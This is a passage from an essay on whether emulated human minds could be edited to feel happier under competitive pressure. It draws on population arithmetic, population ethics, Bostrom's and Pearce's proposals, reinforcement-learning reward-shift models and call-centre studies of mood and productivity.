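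The edit that lowers output by 5% is the most interesting because the worker can afford it. It costs as much as taking half an hour off in a ten-hour day and leaves half the slack unspent. An em free to choose might consider this a much better use of the money than competing for status. But it would still lose ground to workers who declined the edit. Each round multiplies the ratio of unedited to edited workers by 1.00/0.95, or about 1.053. After n rounds the ratio is (1.00/0.95)^n, which reaches 100 when n is about 90.

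Bostrom thinks an upload population could double in days or less. Unedited workers in the model double every six to seven rounds, so if one doubling took two days, the ninety rounds in which edited workers fall from half the population to 1% would take about four weeks.

During those 90 rounds the edited workers increase about 130-fold, which is fast growth even though the unedited ones increase about 13,000-fold. Their trouble starts when hardware becomes scarce and running costs rise. This happens because other workers spend their surplus on copies, and it removes the surplus that had covered the edit. At a running cost of 0.95 the edited workers can only just replace themselves. At 1.00 the unedited workers break even, while the edited population shrinks by 5% a round and halves about every 14 rounds.

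A larger budget would delay this but not prevent it. If St Onge were right about wages, workers could afford every edit in the table, but those who lost 5% of their output would still fall behind rivals who reinvested everything, and by the same factor each round. An unedited em who spends 0.05 on status contests, however, grows no faster than an edited one, and Hanson expects ems to spend most of their free time that way. Over many rounds, clans that bought neither status nor happiness would outgrow both.

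The model may understate the penalty for lost output in jobs that go to the single best clan. A clan with a 3% lead that accepts a 5% loss of output falls about 2% behind the runner-up and immediately loses the job. With a 10% lead, it would still be about 4.5% ahead.

### Adding up the lives

How much the edit improves the world depends on how one adds up the value of lives, and the number of ems is partly chosen. *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'*, a forum post on a paper by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, explains why philosophers would disagree about making more of them. Creating happy digital minds is probably good if adding happy people makes the world better; otherwise, it depends on whether the new minds benefit those who already exist.

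Suppose the amount of hardware is fixed and the edit needs 10% more of it per worker. Hardware that ran 1,000 unedited workers now runs 909 edited ones. On the total view, which sums everyone's welfare, the population's value rises from 1,000 × 1 = 1,000 to 909 × 6 = 5,454. The loss from having 91 fewer workers is small compared with the gain to the rest. On this view, the edit would be an improvement as long as each worker needed less than six times the original hardware.

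A critical-level view subtracts a fixed amount from each life before summing, so a life improves the world only if its welfare is above that level. With a critical level of 2, each unedited worker counts as 1 − 2 = −1 and each edited worker as 6 − 2 = 4, so the edit raises the value of the population from −1,000 to 3,636. The view is attractive because it avoids the "repugnant conclusion" that enough lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller number of excellent ones. But it also implies that the 1,000 unedited workers make the world worse by existing, even though each has a life worth living.

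The edit comes out ahead on both measures here, and would at any other critical level from zero upwards. The measures differ on whether it is good for the unedited workers to exist at all, which matters much more once the population can grow. Suppose a world of edited workers and a world of unedited ones start at the same size, and the edit reduces output by 5%, as in the earlier example. After about 35 rounds there are more than six times as many unedited workers as edited ones, and the total view now ranks the unedited world higher. On the critical-level view, each added copy makes the unedited world worse. A total utilitarian might therefore want to put off the edit until hardware ran short, though this would be hard to justify to the workers.

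The extra hardware also has to be affordable. If the edit needs 10% more hardware, energy and cooling, running costs rise from 0.90 to 0.99, which leaves almost no slack. Hanson expects ems to spend about as much on renting hardware as on energy and cooling, so if only the rent rises by 10%, costs rise to 0.945. An edit that needed 10% more of all three and also lowered output by 5% would leave each worker 0.04 short.

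Both sums can be high even when a few of the lives are terrible. Suppose the edit misfires in 10 of the 909 workers and leaves them at −20. The total falls only from 5,454 to 5,194, and the critical-level value from 3,636 to 3,376. Someone who gives priority to suffering would first ask how bad those ten lives are, how long they last, and whether anyone can end or repair them. On the strictest version of this view, no amount of pleasure for the other 899 makes up for what happens to the ten. On a milder version, suffering counts for more than happiness by some multiple, and the edited population is worse than the original if that multiple is above about 22.

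Giving priority to suffering doesn't always count against the edit, however. A life with a welfare of 1 might be mildly pleasant throughout, or it might contain some dreadful hours that the good hours slightly outweigh. If the edit removes the dreadful hours, people who care most about suffering have a strong reason to want it, though they would also have to count any suffering among the copies on which technicians tested it.

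### Bans, taxes and subsidies

Policy could matter most for the edit that lowers output by 5%, because workers can afford it but competition would still eliminate it. In 2004 Bostrom proposed ways to protect conscious minds with hobbies and friendships, which he calls eudaemonic agents, from more efficient rivals. His remedies change which kinds of mind can multiply, so a government could also use them to protect cheerful workers. He was not writing about mood edits, though, and an em edited to enjoy endless drudgery would hardly count as eudaemonic.

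One option is to stop the more efficient rivals from appearing. Bostrom thinks this is hopeless, because there is no practical and ethical way to get rid of people who would already choose efficiency over leisure. More such people might also develop through ordinary learning and growth. Preventing that could require a "fossilized" society that allowed no experiments, enhancement or reorganisation. The objection is even stronger for moods, since every em starts out unedited.

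A ban on unedited work would be simpler, but Bostrom objects that bans forbid the efficient method even in the jobs where it helps most. An edit might leave a salesman's output unchanged but cut a proofreader's by a fifth, and a ban would force it on both. He prefers to tax the efficient type and subsidise the type worth protecting, so the proofreader could pay the tax and stay anxious.

The transfers needed are small. If edited and unedited workers are equally numerous, a government can transfer 0.025 from each unedited worker to each edited one. Both then have 0.975 to spend, and neither group outgrows the other. Such transfers make even the edit that lowers output by 15% affordable for up to two thirds of the population.

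But this tax takes money from workers whose welfare is 1 and gives it to workers whose welfare is 6. Bostrom could ignore this difficulty in the part of his scenario where the efficient agents have no feelings. One answer is that unedited workers could escape the tax by taking the edit, but then they would be taxed for refusing to let anyone alter their minds. Inspectors would also need a way to check how an em felt, or employers could claim the subsidy for workers who had merely learned to look cheerful. Hanson warned in 1994 that someone could torture an upload without leaving any physical evidence.

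Hanson was fairly tolerant of taxes. He argued that ems would make the world so much richer that everyone could do better by accepting them, "or at worse taxing them", than by delaying or segregating them. He was weighing the gains to humanity as a whole, so his argument offers little guidance on how to spend the revenue.

### Why markets might provide too few good lives

People who value cheerful ems could pay for them, and economists usually want a reason before they tax one kind of worker to support another. Bostrom offers three reasons, and the first is weak property rights. Efficient agents might become powerful enough to rob the others, or to persuade governments to pass laws in their favour. They would also be quicker to claim resources that nobody owns, such as those in space. He admits that a fight over property would not neatly divide the two types. Some of the less efficient agents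 might join the winning side early, and if minds could prove that they had permanently committed to an alliance, these allies might be safe for good once the war was over.

He also worries that values drift. If a few members of a cheerful clan drop the edit in each generation, an equal number of outsiders has to take it up, or the cheerful population slowly disappears. Error-checking would stop accidental changes in copied software, but not an em from changing its mind. Drift seems less of a worry for mood edits than for hobbies, because an em who gives up the edit gains 5% in output but loses most of its happiness. Few who remembered the difference would choose that, though a manager who didn't share the loss might choose it for them.

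The third reason is free-riding. A million people may all want happy minds to exist in the far future, but each knows that a single contribution makes almost no difference, so they all spend their money on something else. This argument fits mood edits poorly when an em pays for its own edit, because the em gets the benefit itself. It applies better to lives that haven't started yet. A future copy can't bargain over its own mood, and the strangers who hope that it will be happy have little reason to pay individually.

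Of the three, only weak property rights seem to threaten an em who already owns its earnings and its settings. That em could buy the edit without help. It needs the government mainly to stop faster-growing rivals from taking what it has.

### One authority for the whole world

Bostrom thinks no single country could keep up such policies for long. A country that allowed only edited work would fall behind one that didn't by the same 5% a round, and after 90 rounds it would have 1% of their combined population. A country that used the tax to keep half its workers edited would take about 180 rounds to fall as far. Governments that saw this coming might abandon the policy before any country had actually lost to a competitor. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could keep the policies up. A singleton is a world order with one top decision-making power, which could be a democratic world government,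 a dictatorship, a stable alliance, a superintelligent machine or even a shared moral code that enforced itself. With no outside competitors, it could give up some output without falling behind.

The argument is strong if the faster-growing country can eventually take over or outbid the slower one. If property rights hold, a country with 1% of the world's workers may keep looking after them well. Bostrom would still count the resources it never acquired as a disastrous loss, but people who care mainly about existing workers, and not about filling the universe with good lives, may find that loss easier to accept.

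Bostrom also raises the main objection to a singleton, that an oppressive regime could become global and permanent. Control over moods makes this worse, because a government could edit away its subjects' wish to be rid of it. Better surveillance and lie detection would make it easier to establish a singleton, but would also make an oppressive one harder to resist. He answers the milder complaint that a singleton would stifle everything new by saying it could permit experiments and step in only if they turned out badly. He leaves open whether anyone should work towards a singleton now.

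### Intervention, exit and a trusted copy

Ten years later, in *Superintelligence*, Bostrom made two more modest suggestions. He saw great value in making it possible for "somebody or something" to intervene if the em economy went badly wrong. This would require less than permanently managing evolution, and nobody would have to know in advance which mood will be most productive. But an authority strong enough to overrule every employer would be close to a singleton, with the same danger of abuse. It might also intervene too late, after the workers who could have paid for better moods had become a tiny minority.

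He also suggests giving ems a way to end their lives if those lives have permanently become worse than nothing. In the model, this would matter most to the ten workers at −20. It would also give employers some reason to keep welfare above zero if replacing a worker were expensive. Saved copies usually make replacement cheap, and the right to exit would have to cover those copies too. Hanson's 1994 article describes a crude version, in which uploads who fear pirates live in bodies whose skulls self-destruct on command. No such device would help an em whose employer had removed its wish to leave, and an em in a passing depression might use it even though it would later have wanted to live.

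Neither suggestion gives workers control of their own moods. The closest thing is a footnote on "safety pacts" in Bostrom's 2004 paper. Before changing itself, an upload would give agents it trusted the power to reverse the change if they judged that its earlier self would not have approved of the result. It could appoint a copy of itself to oversee the process, with authority to undo everything within a set period. Bostrom was thinking of people who modify themselves and whose values might shift by accident. He calls the idea worth exploring but does not develop it.

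An overseer also needs hardware. Running one for one hour in every ten costs 0.09 per worker, which is nearly the entire slack. One full-time overseer for a hundred copies with the same edit would cost each of them only 0.009, so pacts look practical for large clans and expensive for loners. An overseer with an unedited mood might also mistake an edited worker's contentment for a malfunction. The pact would protect only ems who had the legal power to make one. An em who controlled its own settings and chose the better mood would still give up 5% of its output and have fewer copies than a rival that stayed unedited.

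## Raising the level of feeling while behaviour stays the same

An em that takes the edit in this example falls behind because it produces 5% less. An edit that raised all its feelings by the same amount might avoid that loss. Finishing a contract would still feel better than leaving it half done, so the em would have the same reasons to act as before, but even its worst hours would be pleasant. The philosopher David Pearce has proposed something like this for people and animals since 1995.

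### Pearce's gradients of well-being

Pearce (1995) argues in *The Hedonistic Imperative* that genetic engineering and nanotechnology could end suffering in every creature that can feel, over roughly the next thousand years. He calls this the abolitionist project. In his account, pain evolved because it helped animals pass on their genes, whether or not it was good for the animals themselves. He would replace the range from agony to joy with "gradients of bliss", in which every state is pleasant and some are more pleasant than others. A gardener who cut her hand would drop from rapture to mild contentment, and would bandage it to get the rapture back.

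This is quite different from making everyone equally blissful all the time, because feelings still go up and down with events. The gardener still has a reason to bandage her hand. Pearce describes rats that press a lever to stimulate their own reward centres and ignore food and sleep. Because they feel wonderful whatever happens, they have no reason to eat. He thinks a human version would be a legitimate choice for people who want it, but only one option among many, and he complains that critics mistake it for his whole programme.

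In BLTC's *Utopian Neuroscience*, a talk from 2008, Pearce says that boredom could survive as a state that is merely less interesting than fascination, and that someone who prefers Beethoven to Brahms could keep that preference. If he fell under a bus, he would want his friends to feel less happy about life for a while, but not to suffer. He thinks the gap between the best and worst feelings could even grow, with the new worst still better than the best anyone feels today. He also expects that people could learn to find bliss in studying sixteen hours a day, which is longer than the working day Hanson expects of ems.

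Pearce also asks whether happiness is a positional good, one that benefits a person only if others have less of it. His example is height. Being slightly taller than average helps, but if everyone grew, nobody would be better off. He leaves the question open, although he tentatively predicts that our descendants will enjoy gradients of bliss billions of times richer than ours.

Part of the benefit of happiness probably depends on being happier than others. If cheerful people win friends because they look healthy and confident, as Bostrom suggested, they lose that advantage when everyone looks cheerful. But each person still benefits from feeling better when everyone else does too, just as relief from a headache is no less welcome when other people's headaches also stop.

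Pearce doesn't expect natural selection to remove such happy people, because he thinks parents will soon choose their children's genes and few depressed parents will want depressed children. Even a slight preference for cheerful children would then raise mood over the generations, though he accepts that wireheads will always reproduce less. This argument depends on parents making the choice, because they care how their children feel, while a firm that picks which ems to copy may not. Pearce also expects reproduction to become rare and centrally controlled once people stop ageing, whereas Hanson expects the opposite among ems.

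Low mood and submissive behaviour evolved together in social animals. Pearce takes more seriously the objection that people who had lost both might all try to dominate one another. His answer is to increase empathy along with mood. That may be right, but it means that raising mood does not automatically leave behaviour unchanged. An employer who made its clerks more cheerful could also make them all want to be in charge.

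### Whether software can feel better

Pearce's programme is for living brains, and he doubts that it would help ems because he doubts that a digital computer can have experiences. In the BLTC talk, he imagines a critic who asks why people shouldn't upload themselves and reprogram their reward pathways, and replies that sentience in a computer "is not a testable scientific hypothesis". He mentions philosophers who think a unified consciousness depends on quantum coherence, a physical state that an ordinary computer would not reproduce. He doesn't claim to know they are right, but he thinks anyone who uploads in the hope of a happier life is placing a lot of faith in a metaphysical theory.

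Pearce explains his doubt with a comparison to chess. A game is the same whether the pieces are wood, metal or pictures on a screen, because only the moves matter. An upload might make all the moves that the original person would have made. But he says that what it feels like to be a person is essential to who she is, and that nobody knows how to record that and put it into a computer. He says uploading would almost certainly abolish suffering "one way or the other".

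If emulated minds feel nothing, neither low wages nor mood edits affect their welfare. But people who had given up their living brains for the promise of a cheerful life as software would have lost out.

Brian Tomasik, who writes about suffering in animals and machines, defends the opposite view in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014). He points out that a machine running exactly the same algorithms as a human brain would say it was just as puzzled about why it has experiences. People could decide to credit only biological brains with feeling, but he finds that "chauvinistic". If he had a robot friend with whom he shared dreams and fears, he would care about it whatever physics it ran on. He wasn't answering Pearce, who could reply that an unfeeling copy would report the same puzzlement. But Pearce admits that belief in other people's consciousness is also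 a metaphysical theory, though a less controversial one. So neither has a test that could settle the matter.

Tomasik's view is much more convenient for anyone who wants to cheer up ems, but it also makes it harder to say what a uniform rise in feeling would be, as a simple model shows.

### Adding a constant to every reward

Researchers in reinforcement learning study agents that learn by trial and error. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, and it tries to make the total as large as possible over time. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the usual way to add the rewards up. Each one shrinks by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, for every step of delay, so the value of a course of action is

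V = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives after two steps counts as 8.1.

Suppose an engineer adds a constant c to every reward in a task that never ends, with discount factor γ. The value of any course of action rises by c + γc + γ²c + …, which sums to c/(1 − γ). If c = 5 and γ = 0.9, the rise is 5/0.1 = 50. The agent gets this extra 50 whatever it does, so the best course of action stays the same.

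An em that drafts contracts gets a reward of −1 per step for careful work, which is tedious, and −3 for careless work, which brings complaints. Careful work is worth −10 in total and careless work −30, so the em is careful. After the engineer adds 5 to each reward, the rewards are 4 and 2, and the totals are 40 and 20. Every reward is now positive, and careful work is still ahead by 20. Tomasik shows the same for an agent with a fixed lifetime of T steps and no discounting, where adding a constant c to each reward raises the total by Tc whatever the agent does.

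If rewards were feelings, this would prove that gradients of well-being can guide action as well as pleasure and pain do. It would also mean that the edit does not reduce output.

The proof requires the constant to be added at every step. If the engineer adds 5 to the em's reward during working hours but not during rest breaks, the em has a new reason to avoid resting. The proof also assumes that other people don't react to the change. Tomasik mentions a robot that displays its last reward to a roboticist, who smiles at positive numbers and frowns at negative ones. Adding a constant changes how the roboticist behaves, which may change what the robot should do. The same could happen with ems, whose colleagues and customers can see what mood they are in.

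### When the agent can stop or carry on

The result fails when the agent can end the task or make it last longer. *Reinforcement Learning* describes tasks that finish in a terminal state, after which every reward is zero. The engineer's constant applies only until the task ends, so the agent collects more of it when the task lasts longer.

Suppose each step of a tedious job gives a reward of −1, and the agent can finish in two steps or drag the job out to ten. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, finishing in two steps is worth −1.9 and taking ten is worth about −6.5, so the agent finishes quickly. If 5 is added to the reward for each step, finishing in two steps is worth 7.6 and taking ten is worth about 26, so the agent takes all ten.

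The same problem arises when researchers train systems on people's preferences. According to *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), adding a constant to the learned reward function can leave its fit to the preferences unchanged but alter whether the system tends to end its task or prolong it. The paper proposes treating the end of the task as a state that lasts forever and has zero reward. The system then learns how continuing compares with stopping, which it can't learn from choices among different ways of continuing.

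This may not matter much for most of an em's decisions, because the em keeps its raised mood when it moves from one contract to the next. It can matter for the short-lived spurs that do most of the work in Hanson's scenario. An edited spur gains nothing by working slowly if the employer ends every spur at six o'clock, but if the spur itself reports when the job is finished, each extra step is worth having, and it may keep finding small things to improve. The employer could correct this by making the spur feel better about ending, by exactly 50 in the example, which would restore every choice the spur made before the edit. However, it is rather alarming for an employer to have the power to adjust how a worker feels about its own end.

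Like any edit that makes subsistence feel better, this one would lower the wage at which an em agrees to be copied and make the em less likely to use a right to exit. These changes are sensible if the em's life really has become better. But an observer could not be sure from them that the em felt better, because an edit that only made it more reluctant to die would have the same effects.

### Where pain ends and pleasure begins

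Tomasik questions whether a constant shift changes anything for the agent, since it behaves exactly as before. A computer stores a negative number as just another sequence of ones and zeros, and it seems absurd to him that the difference between misery and happiness could depend on which sequence is stored.

He quotes Lenhart Schubert, who taught a course called Machines and Consciousness at the University of Rochester. Schubert considers how to build a robot that learns from pleasure alone. If it enjoys nursing an injured leg, it will injure itself to get that pleasure. If it enjoys avoiding injury, it will look for danger so that it can escape. A designer might instead shift the whole scale upwards, so that injury feels merely less good than health. But if the robot's behaviour doesn't change, it still yells for help when hurt, and Schubert concludes that "the pain would not have been banished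 after all".

Tomasik's later essay *Why organisms feel both suffering and happiness*, on the Reducing Suffering website, shows how little can be concluded from the numbers assigned to experiences. A scale could give a severe headache −5 and a mild one −1, or it could give the severe headache 1042, the mild one 1046, no headache 1047 and pleasant music 1048. The second scale also ranks the experiences correctly and has no negative numbers, but using it would not make the headaches less painful.

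Tomasik tries several ways to find the real zero. He suggests that an experience may be bad if the agent would rather have no experience at all. That would make the sign of a reward matter for an agent that can end its life, but Tomasik notes that he would still tell pain from pleasure if he knew exactly when he would die. Bad experiences may instead be the ones an agent avoids, and good ones the ones it seeks, but an agent that balances a pole could be seeking an upright pole or avoiding a fallen one. He also suggests that pleasure is the state in which things are good enough to carry on as they are. This suits a contented person but fits badly with a simple learning agent, which always tries to increase its reward. Tomasik says he remains very confused about the topic.

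The usual reason to think ems can feel is also a reason to doubt that an edit could raise their level of feeling without changing their behaviour. Tomasik, a functionalist, thinks that what a mind feels depends on how its parts work together, whatever they are made of. On this view an em can feel, but an edit that changes nothing in how its mind works also changes nothing in how it feels. Pearce thinks feelings involve more than function, so he can say that a shift with no effect on behaviour is real, but he has less reason to believe that software feels anything.

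The puzzle has a way out, because an edit can change how a mind works without changing what it produces. Tomasik points out that people with very different hedonic set points hold down jobs. A teacher can get good test results by entertaining students or by threatening to fail them, but the students feel quite different in each case. He also thinks the puzzle is less severe for humans than for the pole balancer, because depressed people behave differently from happy ones. So a real mood edit to an em would leave traces. The em might sing, make more plans for its free time or think less about yesterday's mistake. An employer would need to know whether any of those changes affects the contracts.

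### A signal that resets

Feedback in the brain also keeps pulling human feelings back towards the set point, unlike the rewards in the simple model. Pearce calls this the hedonic treadmill.

The economists Luis Rayo and Gary Becker treat happiness as a signal with a limited range, which could explain why evolution produced such a treadmill. *The pursuit of happiness* (Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan, 2022) summarises a model of this kind. The model treats evolution as an employer who wants descendants and chooses what the worker will enjoy. The worker can only get so happy or unhappy, and cannot tell two levels of happiness apart if they are too close. Under those limits, the most useful kind of happiness depends on comparison and adapts to circumstances.

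Suppose a forager's happiness runs from 0 to 10 and she cannot notice a difference smaller than 1. If the scale has to cover every harvest from 0 to 1,000 nuts, one point stands for 100 nuts, and a bush with 370 feels the same as a bush with 340. If the scale covers only the 300 to 400 nuts she expects this season, one point stands for 10 nuts, and the better bush is three points more enjoyable. Next year harvests run from 600 to 700, and the scale moves up with them. She chooses well in both years, but 650 nuts now make her no happier than 350 did.

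An engineer who wants to raise this forager's mood can't just add 5 to every score, because everything that used to score above 5 would then be stuck at 10 and she could no longer tell those harvests apart. He could squeeze the old scale into the upper half, from 5 to 10, but each point would then stand for 20 nuts, and she would no longer notice a difference of 15 nuts as she used to. A longer scale, from 5 to 15, avoids both problems. Pearce assumes that this is possible when he says that the contrast between feelings could grow. Lengthening the scale may be easier in software, where an engineer can let a simulated cell fire faster than a living one could, but only if the cells that receive the signal can still respond to it correctly.

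### What dissatisfaction does for a learner

Dubey and colleagues asked whether habituation and comparison might be useful even to an agent without these limits. They ran simulations in a grid of 49 squares with walls, poison and traps. An agent received a reward of 1 for every step on the food, −1 on poison and 0 elsewhere. But it learned from a weighted mixture of three signals: the reward itself, the reward minus the value it had come to expect, and the reward minus a fixed aspiration level. They searched through the possible weights and aspiration levels, kept the best agent of each type and added up the plain reward it had collected.

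| Average reward collected | Reward only | Expectation only | Comparison only | Expectation and comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent can stay on the food | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Agent moves to a random square after each visit | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
| Food changes place every 1,250 steps | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |

A corridor of four squares with food at the far end shows why comparison helps. An agent with an aspiration level of 0.95 receives −0.95 on the first empty square. It still values the unvisited next square at 0, so it moves on, gets −0.95 again and soon reaches the food. An agent that learns only from reward gets 0 on the first two squares and has no reason to prefer a new square to an old one, so it wanders back and forth.

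Apart from a change of scale, the comparing agent's rewards are the plain agent's rewards minus a constant. Subtracting the constant can't change which course of action is best, but it helps the agent find that course much faster. Adding a constant slows the agent down. With an aspiration level of −0.1, the agent receives 0.1 on every empty square, and Dubey and colleagues say it would most likely never discover the food.

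An em could get stuck in the same way. Suppose its usual method of drafting gives a reward of 2 per step, for a total of 20, and it guesses that an untried method would total 25. Before the edit, it would try the new method. After the engineer adds 5 to every reward, its estimate for the usual method soon rises to 70, but its guess for the untried method is still 25, so it keeps using the usual one.

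The engineer can prevent this by adding 50 to every estimate in the em's memory at the moment of the edit. A learner of this type corrects its estimates using the difference between what it expected and what it got. The edit adds 5 to the reward and 45 to the discounted value of the next step, which cancels the 50 added to the original estimate, so the em learns exactly as it would have without the edit. (Dubey and colleagues report that optimistic starting estimates do not account for the benefit of comparison, but the same arithmetic seems to imply that a high enough starting estimate would account for it when the aspiration level is fixed and the task is endless.) Nobody knows where to find all these estimates in a human brain, though.

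Another problem is that the agent's expectations can rise and cancel much of the edit. If an agent feels, and learns from, only the difference between its reward and the value it expects, adding 5 to every reward eventually raises its expectations by some amount k. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, they settle when k = 5 − k + 0.9k, which gives k ≈ 4.5. The agent behaves as before and ends up only about 0.5 happier per step. With γ = 0.99, it would keep about 1% of the original rise.

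This is a small-scale version of the treadmill, and it is why Pearce says we must first sabotage the feedback. The table gives a very rough idea of how much that might reduce what an agent collects. An agent without expectations collects about 6% less than one that uses both expectation and comparison when the food moves around, and no less when the food stays where it is.

In larger grids, dissatisfaction can hurt performance if nothing checks it. In a grid of 169 squares, where food is harder to find, the comparing agent collected 103 on average, and adding expectation raised the average to 130. In a simplified version, the comparing agent learned to take three steps to food that was one step away. Eating sent it back to the start, where it had been slightly disappointed on so many visits that it had begun to avoid the food.

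In another task, agents chose repeatedly among ten options with random payoffs. When the options were nearly equal, agents that made comparisons earned the same as the plain agent, about 4,790, but had lower subjective rewards throughout. An edit that removed comparison would not have reduced performance in this case. When the payoffs kept drifting, the best agent was one whose aspirations rose at every step. It earned about 34,600, compared with 32,200 for the plain agent, though the totals varied so much between runs that the gap looks modest. Its subjective reward kept falling even as its earnings rose.

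Dubey and colleagues conclude that in most of these environments the most successful agents are moderately unhappy. For ems, this suggests that contentment hurts performance while a worker is learning but does little harm afterwards. The researchers suggest that an agent might raise its own happiness once it performs well enough, although they did not simulate such an agent. A clan could train a copy in its natural, slightly restless mood, save it, and then raise the mood of the thousands of copies that repeat the task. Like restarting a rested copy, this would suit short, self-contained tasks. An em with a long career would need at least some of its restlessness back whenever its customers or tools changed.

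### What pleasure costs to run

The edit could leave behaviour unchanged and still make a mind more expensive to run if pleasure takes more computing than pain. Bostrom's pessimistic case included the possibility that joyful minds use more energy. Shulman (2012), in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, gives a reason to doubt this by comparing hardware designed to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy with hardware designed to do the same for pain. By default, he expects the two to be equally efficient, because both feelings need similar connections to memory, reflection and decision-making.

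People may find this hard to believe because their worst pains are so much stronger than their best pleasures. Shulman attributes this imbalance to evolution, because an animal loses far more by dying than it gains by mating once. The pain of a deadly injury is therefore stronger than the pleasure of sex. A designer who only wanted to produce the strongest pleasure would have no reason to copy that imbalance.

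In the comments, a reader, Gwern, objected that many more physical states are deadly than healthy, and that pain is easy to cause by stimulating a nerve. Shulman answered that evolution had linked pain to damage, but artificial minds need not keep that link. Gwern replied that a mind with goals in the outside world, and accurate information about it, can't be satisfied until someone has arranged the world to meet those goals, which also takes energy. This seems right for an em that cares whether its contracts are good. It doesn't apply to an em that would be pleased with them either way, but an employer is unlikely to want such an em.

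Knutsson (2017), a philosopher, thinks it may be meaningless to ask whether pleasure or pain is more energy-efficient. He compares it to asking whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient, measured in "fearons" and "pridons" per joule. Until someone defines a unit of pleasure and says how it compares with a unit of pain, nobody can count how many units a joule produces. He adds that even if pleasure and pain took the same energy to produce, hardware for pain might be easier to build.

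An employer can avoid part of Knutsson's objection by comparing how much electricity the same em uses in two moods, which requires no unit of pleasure. But Shulman's symmetry is a poor guide to the result, because his argument concerns minds designed from scratch. An em is a copy of an evolved brain and keeps its evolved arrangement of pains and pleasures.

Some philosophers doubt that there is a symmetrical scale. Magnus Vinding's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* (Center for Reducing Suffering, 2022) describes a view on which we mostly act to relieve needs and desires that bother us, so a perfectly content state would be the best there is. This challenges Pearce, because if every motive is a small discomfort, a gardener who wants to get back to rapture is already slightly uncomfortable, and nobody can be both motivated and entirely free of discomfort. The view seems to fit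 hunger better than curiosity. People often go from one enjoyable thing to another without feeling any lack in between, and Pearce's position requires only that this be possible.

### Why a brain may have no single dial

The models represent reward as one number that can be positive or negative, but brain cells can't fire at a negative rate. Tomasik thinks this may be why brains seem to have partly separate systems for reward and punishment. In one computational model he describes, the chemical messenger dopamine signals reward, serotonin signals punishment, and the brain learns from the difference between the two.

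Tomasik speculates that having two systems also saves energy, building on the economist Yew-Kwang Ng's claim that emotions take the body a lot of energy to produce. If a single system had to signal both good and bad events, its cells would need to fire at a moderate rate all day so that they could slow down when something went wrong. With two systems, the cells in both could fire fairly slowly until something unusual happened.

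An engineer therefore could not raise every feeling by 5 with a single adjustment. Suppose each system runs from 0 to 10. A burn that used to register 8 on the punishment system should now register 3. An uneventful hour, which used to register 0 on both systems, should now register 5 on the reward system. A pleasure that used to register 7 should now register 12, which is above the system's maximum. So the engineer has to reduce activity in the punishment system, keep the reward system active all day and extend its range. Any cell that receives signals from only one of the systems will then receive different signals from before. A constantly active reward system might also raise the em's running costs, if the emulator saves computing power by skipping inactive cells.

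Even a perfect adjustment to reward might not change how an emulation feels. Dubey and colleagues treat an agent's happiness as the signal it learns from, and they acknowledge that this blurs the difference between liking a reward and wanting it, which brain experiments have separated. In *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, Blain and Rutledge (2020) had people learn which choices were likely to pay off, in a task where the size of a reward was unrelated to its probability. Both size and probability affected what people chose, but their happiness from moment to moment followed how far the outcome differed from the probability they had expected, not the size of the reward.

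If ems are like these volunteers, adding 5 to every reward might hardly affect their mood. Surprises about probability also become rarer as a worker learns a job, and pleasant and unpleasant ones tend to cancel out. To improve mood lastingly, an engineer would have to raise the level where it settles on a day without surprises. A model that counts each reward as a dose of happiness has no such level.

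## Experiments on mood and work

The most successful of Dubey and colleagues' simulated agents were moderately unhappy, but their only task was to find food in a grid. An employer choosing a mood for an em would learn more from studies of people doing paid work. When economists and psychologists cheer people up in the laboratory, their output usually rises by roughly 10%. In workplaces, two large studies of call centres had conflicting results on whether a good mood helps or hurts.

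### Sums after a comedy clip

Oswald, Proto and Sgroi, in *Happiness and Productivity*, ran the best-known laboratory test, which they published in its final form in 2015. They picked people at random to watch either a comedy clip or a neutral one, then paid everyone for each set of two-digit numbers they added up correctly. The people they had cheered up produced about 12% more. In a further test, they used chocolate, fruit and drinks in place of the comedy and again found that happier people did more. (Someone who has just received free chocolate might also work harder out of gratitude, so the comedy clip is the better test.)

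The happier people completed more sums but were no more accurate, which suggests that they worked faster or tried harder, not that they became better at arithmetic.

A comedy clip lifts mood only briefly, so Oswald and his co-authors also looked at people who had recently had a bereavement or a serious illness in the family. These people were less happy and did fewer sums. This is better evidence about lasting moods, but it shows less clearly that unhappiness caused the lower output, because bereavements were not randomly assigned and grief also disrupts sleep and concentration.

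The economists' explanation is that unhappy people spend part of their working time worrying. If that is right, an employer of ems could get the same gain by removing the worry, without adding any pleasure. The em would probably feel somewhat better, but not as if it had just watched a comedy.

A brief mood would also be much more useful in ems than in people, because an employer could save a copy of an em just after it had laughed at something and start every shift from that copy. It is unclear whether the extra effort would last until the evening, since the volunteers added numbers for only a short time.

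### Gloomy weeks in British call centres

Bellet, De Neve and Ward (2022), in *Does Employee Happiness Have an Impact on Productivity?*, followed sales staff doing their ordinary jobs at 11 British Telecom call centres for six months from July 2017. Every Thursday the staff received an email survey about how happy they had felt that week, and they answered by clicking one of five faces, from very sad to very happy. The researchers scored the faces 0, 2.5, 5, 7.5 and 10 and matched the scores to the company's records of each person's sales. The main analysis covers 1,157 workers, who sold about 25 products each in an average week.

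The researchers used the weather to test whether mood affects sales, because comparing happy weeks with unhappy ones would not show what causes what, since making a lot of sales might cheer people up. Windows cover between 3% and 59% of the outside walls, depending on the call centre. Fog, rain and snow lowered the mood of staff who could see them, and those staff also sold less. In the buildings with few windows, bad weather had almost no effect on either mood or sales. The customers rang from all over the country, so their mood had little to do with the weather outside the call centre they reached.

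From this they estimate that one extra point of happiness, on the scale from 0 to 10, raises sales by about 12%. Happier staff didn't work longer hours or take shorter breaks. They handled calls a little faster, about 5.3 an hour instead of 5, but nearly all the gain came from turning more calls into sales.

The gain from a good mood depended on what staff were selling. It was close to zero for routine orders, larger for bundles of television and mobile phone contracts, and largest when staff had to persuade existing customers to renew. For complex sales of this kind, the Wellbeing Research Centre's *How we feel matters at work* (2023) estimates the gain at close to 20% per point. A good mood also helped most in weeks when customers across the country were dissatisfied, and made no difference to renewals in weeks when they were fairly content.

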